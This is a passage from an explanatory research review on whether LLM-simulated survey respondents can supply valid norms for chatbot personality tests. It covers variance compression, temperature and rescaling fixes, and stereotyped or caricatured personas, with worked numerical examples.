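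With a two-hour interview and survey answers added to the prompt, the simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers, not far below the 79.5% that people repeated two weeks later. Detailed information about a person clearly helps, but Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still understate how much a population varies.

Correlations can mislead too. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 for the demographic personas on the Big Five, calculated within each person across the five traits. If most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a persona can score well by reproducing this common pattern. The demographic personas' trait scores were off by 0.65 points on the five-point scale, about the same error as giving everyone the sample average. For the interview-based simulations, the correlation within people was 0.83, but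 the correlation across people, which shows how well the model predicts who is more extraverted than whom, was 0.56.

### From one questionnaire to another

A simulated norm is most useful for a test that no human sample has taken, so the model has to predict a person's answers to new items from other information about them. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* tests this directly, using personas that are each built from a real person's answers to a different questionnaire. The study covered 139 pairings of questionnaires with three models.

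For each pairing, the researchers calculated the correlation between real people's answers to the two questionnaires, then the correlation between the real answers to the first and the simulated answers to the second. Across the 139 pairings, the simulated and human correlations agreed at 0.70 to 0.73. The simulated correlations had the right direction in 83% to 87% of cases, but their size was off by 0.19 to 0.32 on average. The study did not compare these results with a simpler statistical method, so it is hard to judge how impressive they are.

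Agreement with individuals was again low, between 0.15 and 0.21. It rose to an average of 0.42 over 19 traits when one of the models, Llama 3.1, received a person's answers to 14 other questionnaires. Agreement was 0.71 for openness but only 0.32 for agreeableness.

Some of the correlations also depended on which questionnaire came first. When Qwen 3.8 received people's answers about empathy and then answered a conscientiousness questionnaire, the two correlated at 0.63. When it received the conscientiousness answers and then answered the empathy questionnaire, they correlated at −0.41. Among people, the order makes no difference. Updating the model may not improve the results either, since the newest of three Llama releases had the weakest results on a small set of 14 pairings.

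Unlike the World Values Survey study, this study found a clear benefit from personas, because it looked at the distribution of answers. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 put 60% of its answers to a six-item scale at the midpoint and never used the second or fourth of the five options. With a real person's Big Five answers in the prompt, it used almost the full range. The variance without a persona was still similar to the variance in human answers, because the remaining answers were at the two ends of the scale. A researcher who checked only the standard deviation would have missed the problem and calculated the wrong percentiles.

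Neither a low correlation with individuals' answers nor a high hit rate settles whether a simulated sample can provide norms. The relevant test is whether the mean, standard deviation and percentiles of its scale scores match those of a human sample, preferably on a personality test. Evidence about individuals is still indirectly useful, because a simulated distribution may match the human one on a known test by luck, or because the researcher adjusted the prompts until it did. If the model also predicts which people score high and which score low, there is more reason to expect a match on a new test.

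Even with more capable models, it remains unclear whether persona prompts reproduce how real people answer. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and still recommends using simulated samples only with great caution.

### What alignment training changes

The GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues tested was close to a base model. Most current studies use models that have gone through post-training. Developers want these models to avoid prejudice and hostility, but a researcher simulating a population needs to include prejudiced and hostile people.

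Lyman and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the base and aligned versions of six open models. In their first study, the models completed a sentence giving the opinion of a persona with a stated attitude, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans. With the same bare prompt, the aligned models added remarks as an AI assistant in about two thirds of their responses and moralised in about 40%, while the base models did each in about 1% of responses or less.

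An instruction not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant reduced the assistant remarks to almost a quarter of responses. Even then, only about 60% of the aligned models' responses matched the persona's stated attitude, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' responses were negative, but only 9% of the aligned models' were.

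In their second study, Lyman and colleagues repeated the task of describing Democrats and Republicans in four words, using the backgrounds of 1,322 real respondents. The base models were more negative than people, and alignment training overcorrected this. It also moved the models further from people in how extreme their words were, but closer in how often they mentioned social groups. The aligned models were much better at giving four words and then stopping.

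These studies concern opinions about groups, not personality. If alignment training has a similar effect on self-descriptions, simulated respondents will rarely describe themselves as cruel or lazy. The norm sample's average agreeableness and conscientiousness will then be too high, which will make a chatbot's T-scores on those traits too low. The highly agreeable GPT-4o personas described earlier fit this pattern.

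Serapio-García and colleagues found that base models mostly gave inconsistent answers to personality questionnaires, so a researcher who uses one to avoid overly pleasant respondents may instead get scores that are largely noise.

### Does fidelity matter for a norm of AI characters?

Someone who wants to compare a chatbot with the characters a model can play may object that human data are irrelevant. Human answers cannot establish how a loyal household robot or a scheming ship's computer should answer, and it is not a defect for either character to answer differently from people.

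The objection holds for a norm that claims to describe only such characters. It does not hold for a norm made of simulated nurses and car dealers if the researcher interprets the scores as comparisons with people. Even a norm of AI characters needs some standard, because without one any list of characters with any answers would qualify.

Researchers can test whether simulated respondents match their assigned characters instead of whether they match real people. Lyman and colleagues recommend a test like their first study to anyone who wants a model to express a particular viewpoint, and it requires no human data. For a norm sample, it would check whether each simulated respondent completes the questionnaire, stays in character and gives answers that fit its description.

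Two of the original four criteria also apply here. Under backward continuity, a judge who sees only the answers should be able to tell the household robot from the ship's computer. Under forward continuity, the answers should follow naturally from the description. Pattern correspondence needs a substitute because there are no human data for comparison. One could instead compare a character's answers with its conduct in a story. For example, a ship's computer that rates itself as deceitful should also deceive the crew when the plot allows it.

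A model can pass some of these checks too easily. If the description calls the computer dishonest and the item asks about dishonesty, the model only has to match the words. The trait statements in *MindShift* had the same weakness. A harder test would describe what the computer has done, without naming any trait, and check whether the answers fit that behavior. Villains need extra checking because the aligned models in Lyman and colleagues' study departed most from the persona when its attitude was negative. If the model softened the villains, the norm would have too few low scores for honesty.

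Even perfectly faithful characters form a norm only for the population they represent. The researcher has to define that population, for example as all 275 roles of Lu and colleagues in equal numbers, or as the roles users request, weighted by how often they request them. The simulated sample should then reproduce the distribution of scores in that population. If those scores follow a normal curve, a T-score of 60 for honesty would mean that the chatbot is more honest than about 84% of those characters, but not necessarily more honest than most people.

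## Do simulated respondents differ from one another as much as people do?

Simulated respondents usually differ from one another less than people do. This pattern, called variance compression, makes the norm's standard deviation too small, so ordinary scores look extreme.

Suppose an agreeableness scale has a human norm with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and a simulated norm with a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The table shows how four invented chatbots would score against each norm, assuming both are normally distributed.

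| Raw score | T-score, human norm | Percentile | T-score, simulated norm | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 44 | 28th | 30 | 2nd |
| 3.9 | 54 | 67th | 50 | 50th |
| 4.2 | 59 | 80th | 59 | 80th |
| 4.6 | 64 | 92nd | 70 | 98th |

The first chatbot is a little less agreeable than the average person, but it looks highly disagreeable against the simulated norm. The higher mean alone would lower every T-score by about 4 points, and the smaller standard deviation doubles the difference between any two chatbots' T-scores. The two errors cancel at a score of 4.2, so a researcher who checked only that score would find nothing wrong. About 28% of real people would score below 30 on the simulated norm, although only about 2% of a norm sample should.

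### Three kinds of spread

Studies of simulated respondents use the word "variance" for three different quantities. Take a simulated nurse who completes a ten-item agreeableness scale:

- The spread between respondents is how much the nurse's scale score differs from the scores of other personas.
- The spread across items is how much the nurse's ten answers differ from one another. The variances in *SAC* are of this kind.
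- The spread across repeats is how much the nurse's score changes when the model takes the test again with the same persona prompt.

The standard deviation used in a z-score should measure only how much respondents differ from one another. If a thousand personas all gave the same set of answers to ten items, those answers could still range from 1 to 5 across the items, but the norm's standard deviation would be zero.

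Variation across repeats does add something to the spread between respondents. Let B be the variance of the personas' long-run average scores, and W the variance of one persona's scores across repeats. If each persona takes the test n times and the researcher averages the results, the variance of the norm sample is

B + W / n

People normally take a test once, so a human norm includes all of W. A simulated norm should therefore use one run per persona. Averaging ten runs measures each persona more precisely, but it removes nine tenths of W and makes the norm narrower.

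### Two thousand personas written by GPT-4

Averaging affects the results that de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) reported in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*. They had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three short phrases. One persona is a 24-year-old graphic designer who always has a sketchbook and follows design trends. A later version of GPT-4 then rated each persona on a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory.

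The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to 0, so the model nearly always gave its most likely answer. Each persona took the test ten times with the items in random order, and the researchers averaged its ten answers to each item.

The item means correlated at 0.93 with those from an earlier human study. This is a strong result for the order of the items, since GPT-4 and people largely agreed on which statements describe a typical person. But GPT-4's means were closer to the ends of the scale, and a correlation between means provides no information about spread. These are six of the ten items:

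| Item | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest possible for single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a thorough job | 4.89 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Tends to be lazy | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Gets nervous easily | 2.21 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Is generally trusting | 3.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Has an active imagination | 4.02 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 3.53 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The last column, calculated from the means, shows the smallest standard deviation a group of people could have if each person answered once. Each answer is a whole number, so a group averaging 4.89 has the least spread when 89% answer 5 and 11% answer 4, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.89 × 0.11), or 0.31. On the first four items, GPT-4's personas have less spread than the minimum for their mean, which is possible only because of the averaging.

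De Winter and colleagues compared their means, but not their standard deviations, with those of the human study, so the size of the gap in spread on these items is unknown. They also averaged each persona's answers over several runs, and the averages don't show how much wider the spread would have been with one run per persona.

The trait scores would make a poor norm in any case. Conscientiousness was the sum of two items and could range from 2 to 10, but the personas had a mean of 9.72 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A chatbot that scored 10 would get a T-score of only 56, and one that scored 9 would get 34. Extraversion and openness had standard deviations of 1.30, about three times as large, probably because a job and a hobby reveal more about whether someone is sociable or imaginative than about whether they finish their work.

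Some correlations between traits also differed from those in human research. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at −0.26 among the personas, but at 0.21 among people. Extraversion and psychopathy correlated at 0.50 among the personas, but at almost zero among people.

De Winter and colleagues then created four more sets of 2,000 personas. They asked for realistic names in the first, realistic names and personalities in the second, descriptions in Big Five terms in the third, and film-like characters such as Indiana Jones in the fourth. The correlations between traits changed little in the first two sets and more in the other two. Among the film characters, the standard deviation rose from 2.48 to 10.19 for psychopathy and from 3.35 to 9.98 for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others.

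A chatbot five points above average on psychopathy would have a T-score of 70 among the original personas and 55 among the film characters.

### Comparisons with matching people

A fairer test of compression is to describe real people to the model and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of theirs. Suchecki and Florès cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024) for the finding that synthetic answers vary too little. More capable models and longer personas have not eliminated this problem. Peng and colleagues used long personas, and the simulated answers still had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes.

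Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the spread in answers comes from the persona. They predicted each answer from the 31 attributes in the persona prompt, for both the models and the matching Europeans. The table gives each variance as a share of the total variance among people, averaged over 15 questions.

| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
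| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Gemini's total variance of 0.87 is fairly close to the human one, corresponding to a standard deviation 93% as large. But the model exaggerates differences between people with different backgrounds and values, and leaves out most of the differences among people whose backgrounds and values are alike. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report by Smith (2026), also describes exaggerated differences between demographic groups, along with some answers that almost all simulated respondents gave.

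In a norm for the whole population, exaggerated differences between profiles can hide the compressed variation among people with the same profile, but they can't do so in a norm for one group. If everyone in the norm sample had the same profile, only the unexplained variance would remain. Gemini's standard deviation would be about 56% of the human one (√(0.26 / 0.81)), and GPT-5-mini's about 43%. Separate norm tables for narrow groups would therefore be less accurate than the overall table suggests.

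Compression can also occur mainly at one end of a scale. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas matched to the population in age, education, region and sex. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered for the personas. The test had seven items on computer skills and seven on mobile devices, with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much"). These are self-rated skills, not personality traits, but many personality questionnaires use the same kind of scale.

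The researchers used a Rasch model, which predicts each answer from the respondent's level and the item's difficulty. They estimated the difficulties from the human answers and used those difficulties to place people and personas on the same scale. The personas' standard deviation was 62% of the people's for computers and 73% for mobile devices.

Most of the respondents the simulation failed to reproduce were low scorers. People chose the lowest answer in 21.5% of their responses to the computer items, and the model did so in 0.2%. About 14% of people chose it for all seven computer items, but no persona did. On the mobile scale, the middle half of the personas was almost as spread out as the middle half of the people (a ratio of 0.97), so a researcher looking only at typical respondents would have missed the personas' narrower overall spread.

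Cronbach's alpha did not reveal the problem either. It was about 0.94 for the simulated answers, within 0.02 of the human values. If every respondent's answers moved halfway towards the average, the item variances and the variance of the total score would fall to a quarter of what they were, so alpha would stay the same. The high reliabilities in Serapio-García and colleagues' study are therefore no evidence that simulated respondents vary enough.

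Di Cursi and colleagues found similar evidence with a personality test. They gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as the people who wrote them. The models were more accurate for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very low or very high scores, the models often gave central values, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

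### Why the answers are too similar

One proposed cause is that a model, given a persona and an item, puts nearly all the probability on one answer, whereas people who fit the same description would give several different answers. Song and Hong ran 200 personas three times each and found that a persona's answers varied only about a third as much as the Rasch model predicts for people. Suchecki and Florès repeated 1,000 personas three times with GPT-5-mini, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the variance among people that the persona did not explain.

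Song and Hong used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a low temperature can't explain their result. They suggest that the reasoning the model writes before each answer may narrow the distribution.

Sparse persona descriptions are another cause. If a description doesn't mention a trait, nothing in it moves the model away from a typical answer. This would explain why GPT-4o's personas in *The Personality Trap* varied widely in extraversion, which the researchers had specified, but little in agreeableness, which they had not.

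Even relevant information may have too little effect on the model's answers. Song and Hong added real people's records of internet access and use to some personas. For the 25 personas who had not used the internet in the past month, the model gave the lowest answer to 17% of the computer items, while people who reported the same gave it to 78%. The model mostly chose the second-lowest answer instead, so its ratings were too mild even though the personas included the right information.

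Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency towards the model's usual answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answers with full personas differed on average by 0.175 from its answers without any personal information, and by 0.252 from the real people's answers.

Post-training may contribute to all of this. Suchecki and Florès cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, makes its outputs less diverse. They consider this a plausible but unproven cause of compression. A direct test would give the same personas to a model before and after post-training. It would also have to separate B from W, because a base model's wider spread could be mostly noise.

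### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to make the output more random. At temperature τ, an answer with original probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Suppose a persona prompt leads to probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% for the answers 3, 4 and 5. At a temperature of 2, these become 16%, 68% and 16%, and the standard deviation of the answer rises from 0.32 to 0.57.

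Raising the temperature affects a scale score much less than a single item, because random departures on different items tend to cancel. On a ten-item scale, the random part of the standard deviation would rise only from 0.10 to 0.18. If the personas' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the total would rise from 0.36 to 0.39, still far below the invented human norm's 0.70. A researcher could keep raising the temperature until the standard deviations matched, if the answers remained usable, but the extra spread would be noise and would not include people who are disagreeable on most items.

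Most survey simulations use a temperature of 0.7, according to Deshpande and colleagues (2026) in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. Peng and colleagues got their best results, judged mainly by agreement with individuals, at a temperature of 0. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* that temperatures above 0.5 produced conversational replies that were hard to use as ratings. Song and Hong also cite Säuberli and colleagues (2025), who tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions and found that adjusting the temperature only partly corrected the models' overconfident answers.

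A related approach is to ask the model for a probability distribution over answers for each persona, instead of one answer. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a study of 996 Americans in which researchers at the survey company Prolific tried this. Asking for distributions reduced the error in the simulated distributions by 35% to 48%, but no method they tried was as accurate as a second human sample.

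Asking the model for a distribution of answers helps with individual questions about politics or products, but a scale score combines several items. If the researcher draws each answer independently from its own distribution, the extra variation largely cancels out in the score, as it does with a higher temperature. Avoiding this would require the model to give a distribution for the whole scale score or for complete sets of answers.

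The Prolific study also raises doubts about using personas at all. Demographic personas had roughly three times the error of asking once for the population's distribution of answers. The method that was worst at reproducing distributions was among the best at identifying the most popular answer, so a high hit rate can mislead here too.

### Adding interviews and trait scores

Richer personas supply some of the missing information. In the Prolific study, adding interview transcripts to the demographic personas halved the loss of variance, but the results were still worse than those from the single request.

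Interviews about personality may work better for personality tests. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 questions designed to draw out people's traits. For example, an interviewer can ask someone to describe a moment when a work of art inspired them, instead of asking whether they value art. The researchers collected 357 interviews of about 34 minutes each. Seven models then answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, using the transcripts as personas.

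One study compared interview-based simulated respondents with 1,559 people and with two other kinds of simulated respondents. PersonaChat characters clustered near the centre of the human distribution and had the least accurate standard deviations. Respondents built from trait adjectives had more accurate standard deviations but lay too far towards the extremes. The interview-based respondents came closest to the human distribution. These results are a reason for caution about norms like *MindShift*'s, which rely on PersonaChat characters, with or without added trait statements.

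Wang and colleagues correlated the simulated standard deviations with the human ones across items and traits. This is one of the measures favouring the interviews, but it should be interpreted with caution because it is high if the traits that vary most among people also vary most in the simulation. If every simulated standard deviation were half the human one, the correlation would be 1, but the T-scores would be wrong. The average error in the standard deviations is a better guide for a norm, and on that measure the interviews and the adjectives both did much better than PersonaChat.

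The benefit also depends on the model. Zhang, Liang and colleagues simulated 19 staff members of after-school programmes on a questionnaire about exercise. Adding interviews made the answers of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more diverse, but the benefit did not hold across all three models they tested. With only 19 people, the estimates of spread are very uncertain.

A simpler option is to include the person's trait scores in the persona. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, Stojanov (2026) had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs as each of 177 people. Some personas contained only demographic information, and others also included the person's Big Five scores. Adding the scores greatly reduced the compression but made the model only modestly better at identifying who scored high or low on each construct.

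Assigning trait scores to simulated respondents cannot produce a valid norm for the Big Five, because the researcher would be supplying the distribution that the norm is supposed to provide. Trait scores are more useful for a new test. A researcher could take trait profiles from an existing human dataset and have the model answer the new items under each profile. The spread of scores would be most believable on scales closely related to the Big Five. On other scales, the simulated respondents would probably still be too similar to one another.

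Interviews are harder to justify for a single test. Researchers who interview 357 people for half an hour each could also have them complete the questionnaire, as Wang and colleagues did. Interviewing makes more sense if researchers reuse the transcripts for many later tests.

### Rescaling the scores

A researcher can also correct the spread afterwards. If the human mean and standard deviation are M_h and SD_h, and the simulated ones are M_s and SD_s, each simulated score X becomes

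M_h + (X − M_s) × SD_h / SD_s

The rescaled norm has exactly the human mean and standard deviation. But a chatbot's T-score depends on the norm only through those two values, so anyone who has them can calculate the T-score without the simulated respondents.

Rescaling would be useful only if a researcher could estimate the compression on an old test and apply the same correction to a new one. In the invented example, the simulated standard deviation was half the human one. If this ratio held for every scale, doubling the simulated standard deviation would correct the spread of a norm that has no human data, although the mean could still be wrong.

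The ratio is not stable enough to correct one scale with the ratio from another. In Song and Hong's study, it was 0.62 for computer skills and 0.73 for mobile devices, even though the model and personas were the same and the items were very similar. Correcting the mobile scale with the computer ratio would make its standard deviation almost a fifth too large, and a T-score of 70 would become 67. The ratio also varies between models, and de Winter and colleagues' results with film characters suggest that it can change severalfold with the personas.

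Even rescaling by the correct ratio would not restore the missing low scorers on the mobile scale. The middle half of that distribution was already about as wide as it should be, so stretching the whole distribution to match the human standard deviation would make the middle half about a third too wide.

A small human sample would avoid these assumptions. If scores follow a normal curve, a standard deviation estimated from 100 people has a standard error of about 7%. A sample of 100 is below EFPA's minimum for a norm, but this error is smaller than the compression in most of these studies. Human samples cannot be used for items that apply only to AI systems.

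## Are the simulated respondents people or stereotypes?

Respondents simulated from short descriptions are usually closer to stereotypes than to people. Many of their answers exaggerate the traits stereotypically linked to the persona's group. These caricatures can make a norm misleading even when its mean and standard deviation match those of human respondents. Longer descriptions only partly prevent caricatures.

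### How a short description becomes a caricature

A persona prompt that describes a retired nurse who dislikes crowds leaves the model to infer the nurse's honesty, temper and tidiness. A real nurse would answer from a lifetime of experience, much of it unrelated to nursing, but the model tends to give almost every nurse in the sample the answers most strongly associated with nurses.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces this problem to the training data. Online text seldom reveals its author's identity. Text that mentions someone is blind or nonbinary is often about that identity, and its author may well be an outsider. A label in a persona prompt therefore steers the model towards what people write about a group rather than what its members write. Training also rewards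 the model for predicting the most likely text, which discourages less common answers.

Stating one attribute of a simulated respondent can change others that the researcher never mentioned. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), several personality traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism, had a larger effect than the character's stated gender on how gender-stereotyped a model's stories were.

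The personas in *The Personality Trap* show a similar effect between traits. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas, extraversion on the Eysenck questionnaire correlated at 0.86 with agreeableness and at −0.68 with conscientiousness on the Big Five Inventory, even though the Eysenck questionnaire did not cover either of those traits. This means Claude's introverts tended to be less kind and more diligent than its extraverts.

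### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a way to measure caricature in free text. The paper counts a persona's text as caricature if it can be distinguished from a generic person's text on the same topic (individuation) and exaggerates the persona's characteristic features at the expense of the topic.

One study had GPT-4 write forum posts for 15 personas, such as "a Black person", "a conservative person" and "a person". The posts covered 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific version, with 100 posts for every combination of persona and topic. To measure individuation, the researchers trained a classifier to tell each persona's posts from the generic person's. The lowest average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

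To measure exaggeration, they gave each text a score s, which is higher when the text resembles the persona's typical wording and lower when it resembles the topic's. They then calculated

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s_topic is the average score of the generic person's posts on the topic, and s_persona is the average score of the persona's posts when the prompt names no topic. A result of 0 means the persona writes about the topic like the generic person, and a result of 1 means it writes as it does when the prompt names no topic.

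The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores on the forum. On the topic of reading guitar music, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about gender, authenticity and inclusion, while the male persona praised the guide's clear instructions. Exaggeration was also greater for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships than for specific ones. Many personality items are also broad and uncontroversial, so they may be especially prone to caricature, although Cheng and colleagues studied free text rather than ratings.

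Their method compares a persona with the model's own generic person, so it cannot show how much the persona differs from real people. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. The simulated women had fairly low scores, but one of them still fit a stereotype by writing enthusiastically about her new vacuum cleaner.

Wang and colleagues compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 Americans across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The models answered with the same identities in their prompts.

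The researchers used six measures of similarity on four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity. On the question of what life is like for the group in America, the models' answers for White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it answered a question on immigration by mentioning that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

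This misportrayal depended on the question. For White people, it appeared in only 15 of 48 comparisons on political topics, and it did not appear when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive.

Nearly every model also gave less varied answers than the group's members did. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories. One model gave less varied answers than people even though its developers had removed moralising examples from its training data, so alignment training cannot be the only cause.

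Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought the answers closer to those of group members, but not all the way. This method doesn't help with identities that a name doesn't reveal, such as impaired vision.

### Inventing people from their test answers

The models in *The Personality Trap* also had to infer each persona's gender, race, religion and politics from the questionnaire answers. All five received the same 826 questionnaires, which GPT-4o had completed while playing students. These simulated students were 79% women and had an average age of about 19.

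The table gives percentages for the invented populations. For the last column, the researchers changed the answers so that every questionnaire had the highest possible score on psychoticism, Eysenck's term for a trait linked to aggression and antisocial behaviour.

| Model | Women | Men | Nonbinary | White | Nonbinary, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
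| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

The models received identical input, so the large differences in gender come from the models themselves. The invented people were also about ten years older than the students, and most lived in large American cities. Llama 3.2 3B produced no women, so a researcher could not use its personas to make a separate norm table for women.

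The last column shows how strongly a trait can change an unstated identity. According to the paper, no known research links high psychoticism to being nonbinary, and the paper warns that the association could portray a minority as disordered. The association may arise because the psychoticism scale includes items on drugs, ignoring rules and whether marriage is old-fashioned. In one example, GPT-4o turned answers to such items into Alex, a progressive, nonbinary freelance artist in Portland, Oregon.

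The personas also echoed the wording of the questionnaire, although the models were instructed not to refer to the original questions. One item was "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?", and in one description Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". As with the trait statements in *MindShift*, the model can answer by matching the item to the description. This probably contributed to the correlation of 0.99 between GPT-4o's extraversion scores on the Eysenck questionnaire and the Big Five Inventory.

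### What caricatures do to a norm table

Caricatures make differences between groups too large and differences within groups too small. As in the European survey simulations, one error can hide the other in the overall standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, the total variance is

(standard deviation within groups)² + (gap between group means)² / 4

Suppose half of a norm sample are nurses and half are car dealers. The invented figures below are mean agreeableness scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

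| | Nurses | Car dealers | Everyone | Share of variance explained by job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.8 (0.67) | 3.4 (0.67) | 3.6 (0.70) | 8% |
| Simulated respondents | 4.2 (0.36) | 3.0 (0.36) | 3.6 (0.70) | 73% |

The gap between jobs is three times as large in the simulated sample as in the human one, and the spread within each job is about half as large. But the two samples have the same overall mean and standard deviation, so a chatbot scoring 4.2 gets a T-score of 59 against either full sample.

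The errors appear when a researcher compares the chatbot with people in one job. Compared with nurses, the chatbot would have a T-score of 56 using the human norm and 50 using the simulated one. Compared with car dealers, it would have a T-score of 62 using the human norm and 83 using the simulated one.

The match also depends on having equal numbers of nurses and car dealers. If the share of nurses rose to 80%, the human mean would rise by 0.12 and the simulated mean by 0.36. Simulated norms are therefore more sensitive than human norms to mistakes in the population's make-up.

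Surveys of attitudes show the same pattern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models with demographic personas in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. The models reproduced overall answer distributions reasonably well, especially when they gave a probability for each answer. But political views explained 60% to 69% of the variance in the personas' attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10% among people. For confidence in banks, political views explained up to 67% of the variance among personas and about 1.5% among people.

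More capable models do not seem to stereotype less. Chen and colleagues found more stereotyping in Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models with American survey respondents. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest OpenAI model tested, had the most extreme results. Its gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times the human gap, and its standard deviation within each party was 41% of the human one.

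Simulated respondents don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), simulated fact-checkers differed less between demographic groups than real ones did. Their task was to judge whether statements were true, which depends less on identity than answering a question about gender roles does.

A stereotype can also produce a correct group difference. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) reports that a GPT model reproduced differences between Americans and South Koreans on a short Big Five test, but leaves open whether stereotypes were the reason.

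### Fictional and archetypal personas

Archetypes are meant to be exaggerated. A "Tough Cop" who answers every item toughly is a faithful simulation. But writers choose characters for drama, so a list of memorable characters will probably have too many people at the extremes and too few in the middle.

Suppose that half of a cast are heroes who average 4.6 on honesty and half are villains who average 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each half. The overall mean is 3.0, a score that almost no character has, and the overall standard deviation is 1.6. Two chatbots scoring 4.4 and 4.8 would receive nearly equal T-scores of 59 and 61. But they would be at the 58th and 92nd percentiles of the cast, because the first is less honest than most heroes and the second is more honest than most of them. Including the villains makes the standard deviation so large that differences among honest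 characters barely change their T-scores.

Models also differ in how they simulate extreme characters. When *The Personality Trap* maximised neuroticism in the questionnaires, every persona from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6 out of 6 on that trait, while those from GPT-3.5 averaged 4.05. The same set of characters can therefore produce very different norms depending on which model simulates them.

Such a cast cannot represent people, even if it produces a wide range of answers. Wang and colleagues found that short profiles written by crowdworkers gave the most varied responses on three of four models. On the fourth, star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types, such as "introverted and intuitive", also did well. They call this variety coverage and consider it useful for finding unusual reactions to a product. But coverage only requires each kind of answer to appear at least once, and a norm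 needs them in the right proportions.

A researcher could get meaningful proportions by drawing characters at random from a defined collection, such as all speaking parts in a particular set of novels. The norm would then represent those novels' characters, including the minor ones, and extreme personalities would be as common in it as they are in the novels. A hand-picked list can serve as a fixed basis for comparison if everyone uses the same list and the same model, but a percentile would show only a position within that list.

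### Do richer backgrounds solve the problem?

A longer description should reduce caricature if the cause is that the model has too little information, but much depends on who supplies the details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that as models wrote more of each description, the descriptions became more positive and often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community". A norm built from these personas would probably have too high a mean for agreeableness.

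Details from real people are more promising. Park and colleagues found smaller ideological gaps on the General Social Survey when they gave the model people's survey answers, with or without interviews, than when they gave it only demographics. But real details do not always help. Peng and colleagues still list stereotyping among the main distortions in simulations built from hundreds of answers per person. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), personas with details about the original participants gave much the same design preferences as generic personas with no features.

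In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used the data of Peng and colleagues to measure how much the added information contributes. They subtracted the average human answer to each question, leaving only people's differences from the average. GPT-4.1 predicted 0.1% of the variance in these differences with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a person's full record. In a related dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61% of this variance was stable over time, so random changes of mind explain only part of the shortfall.

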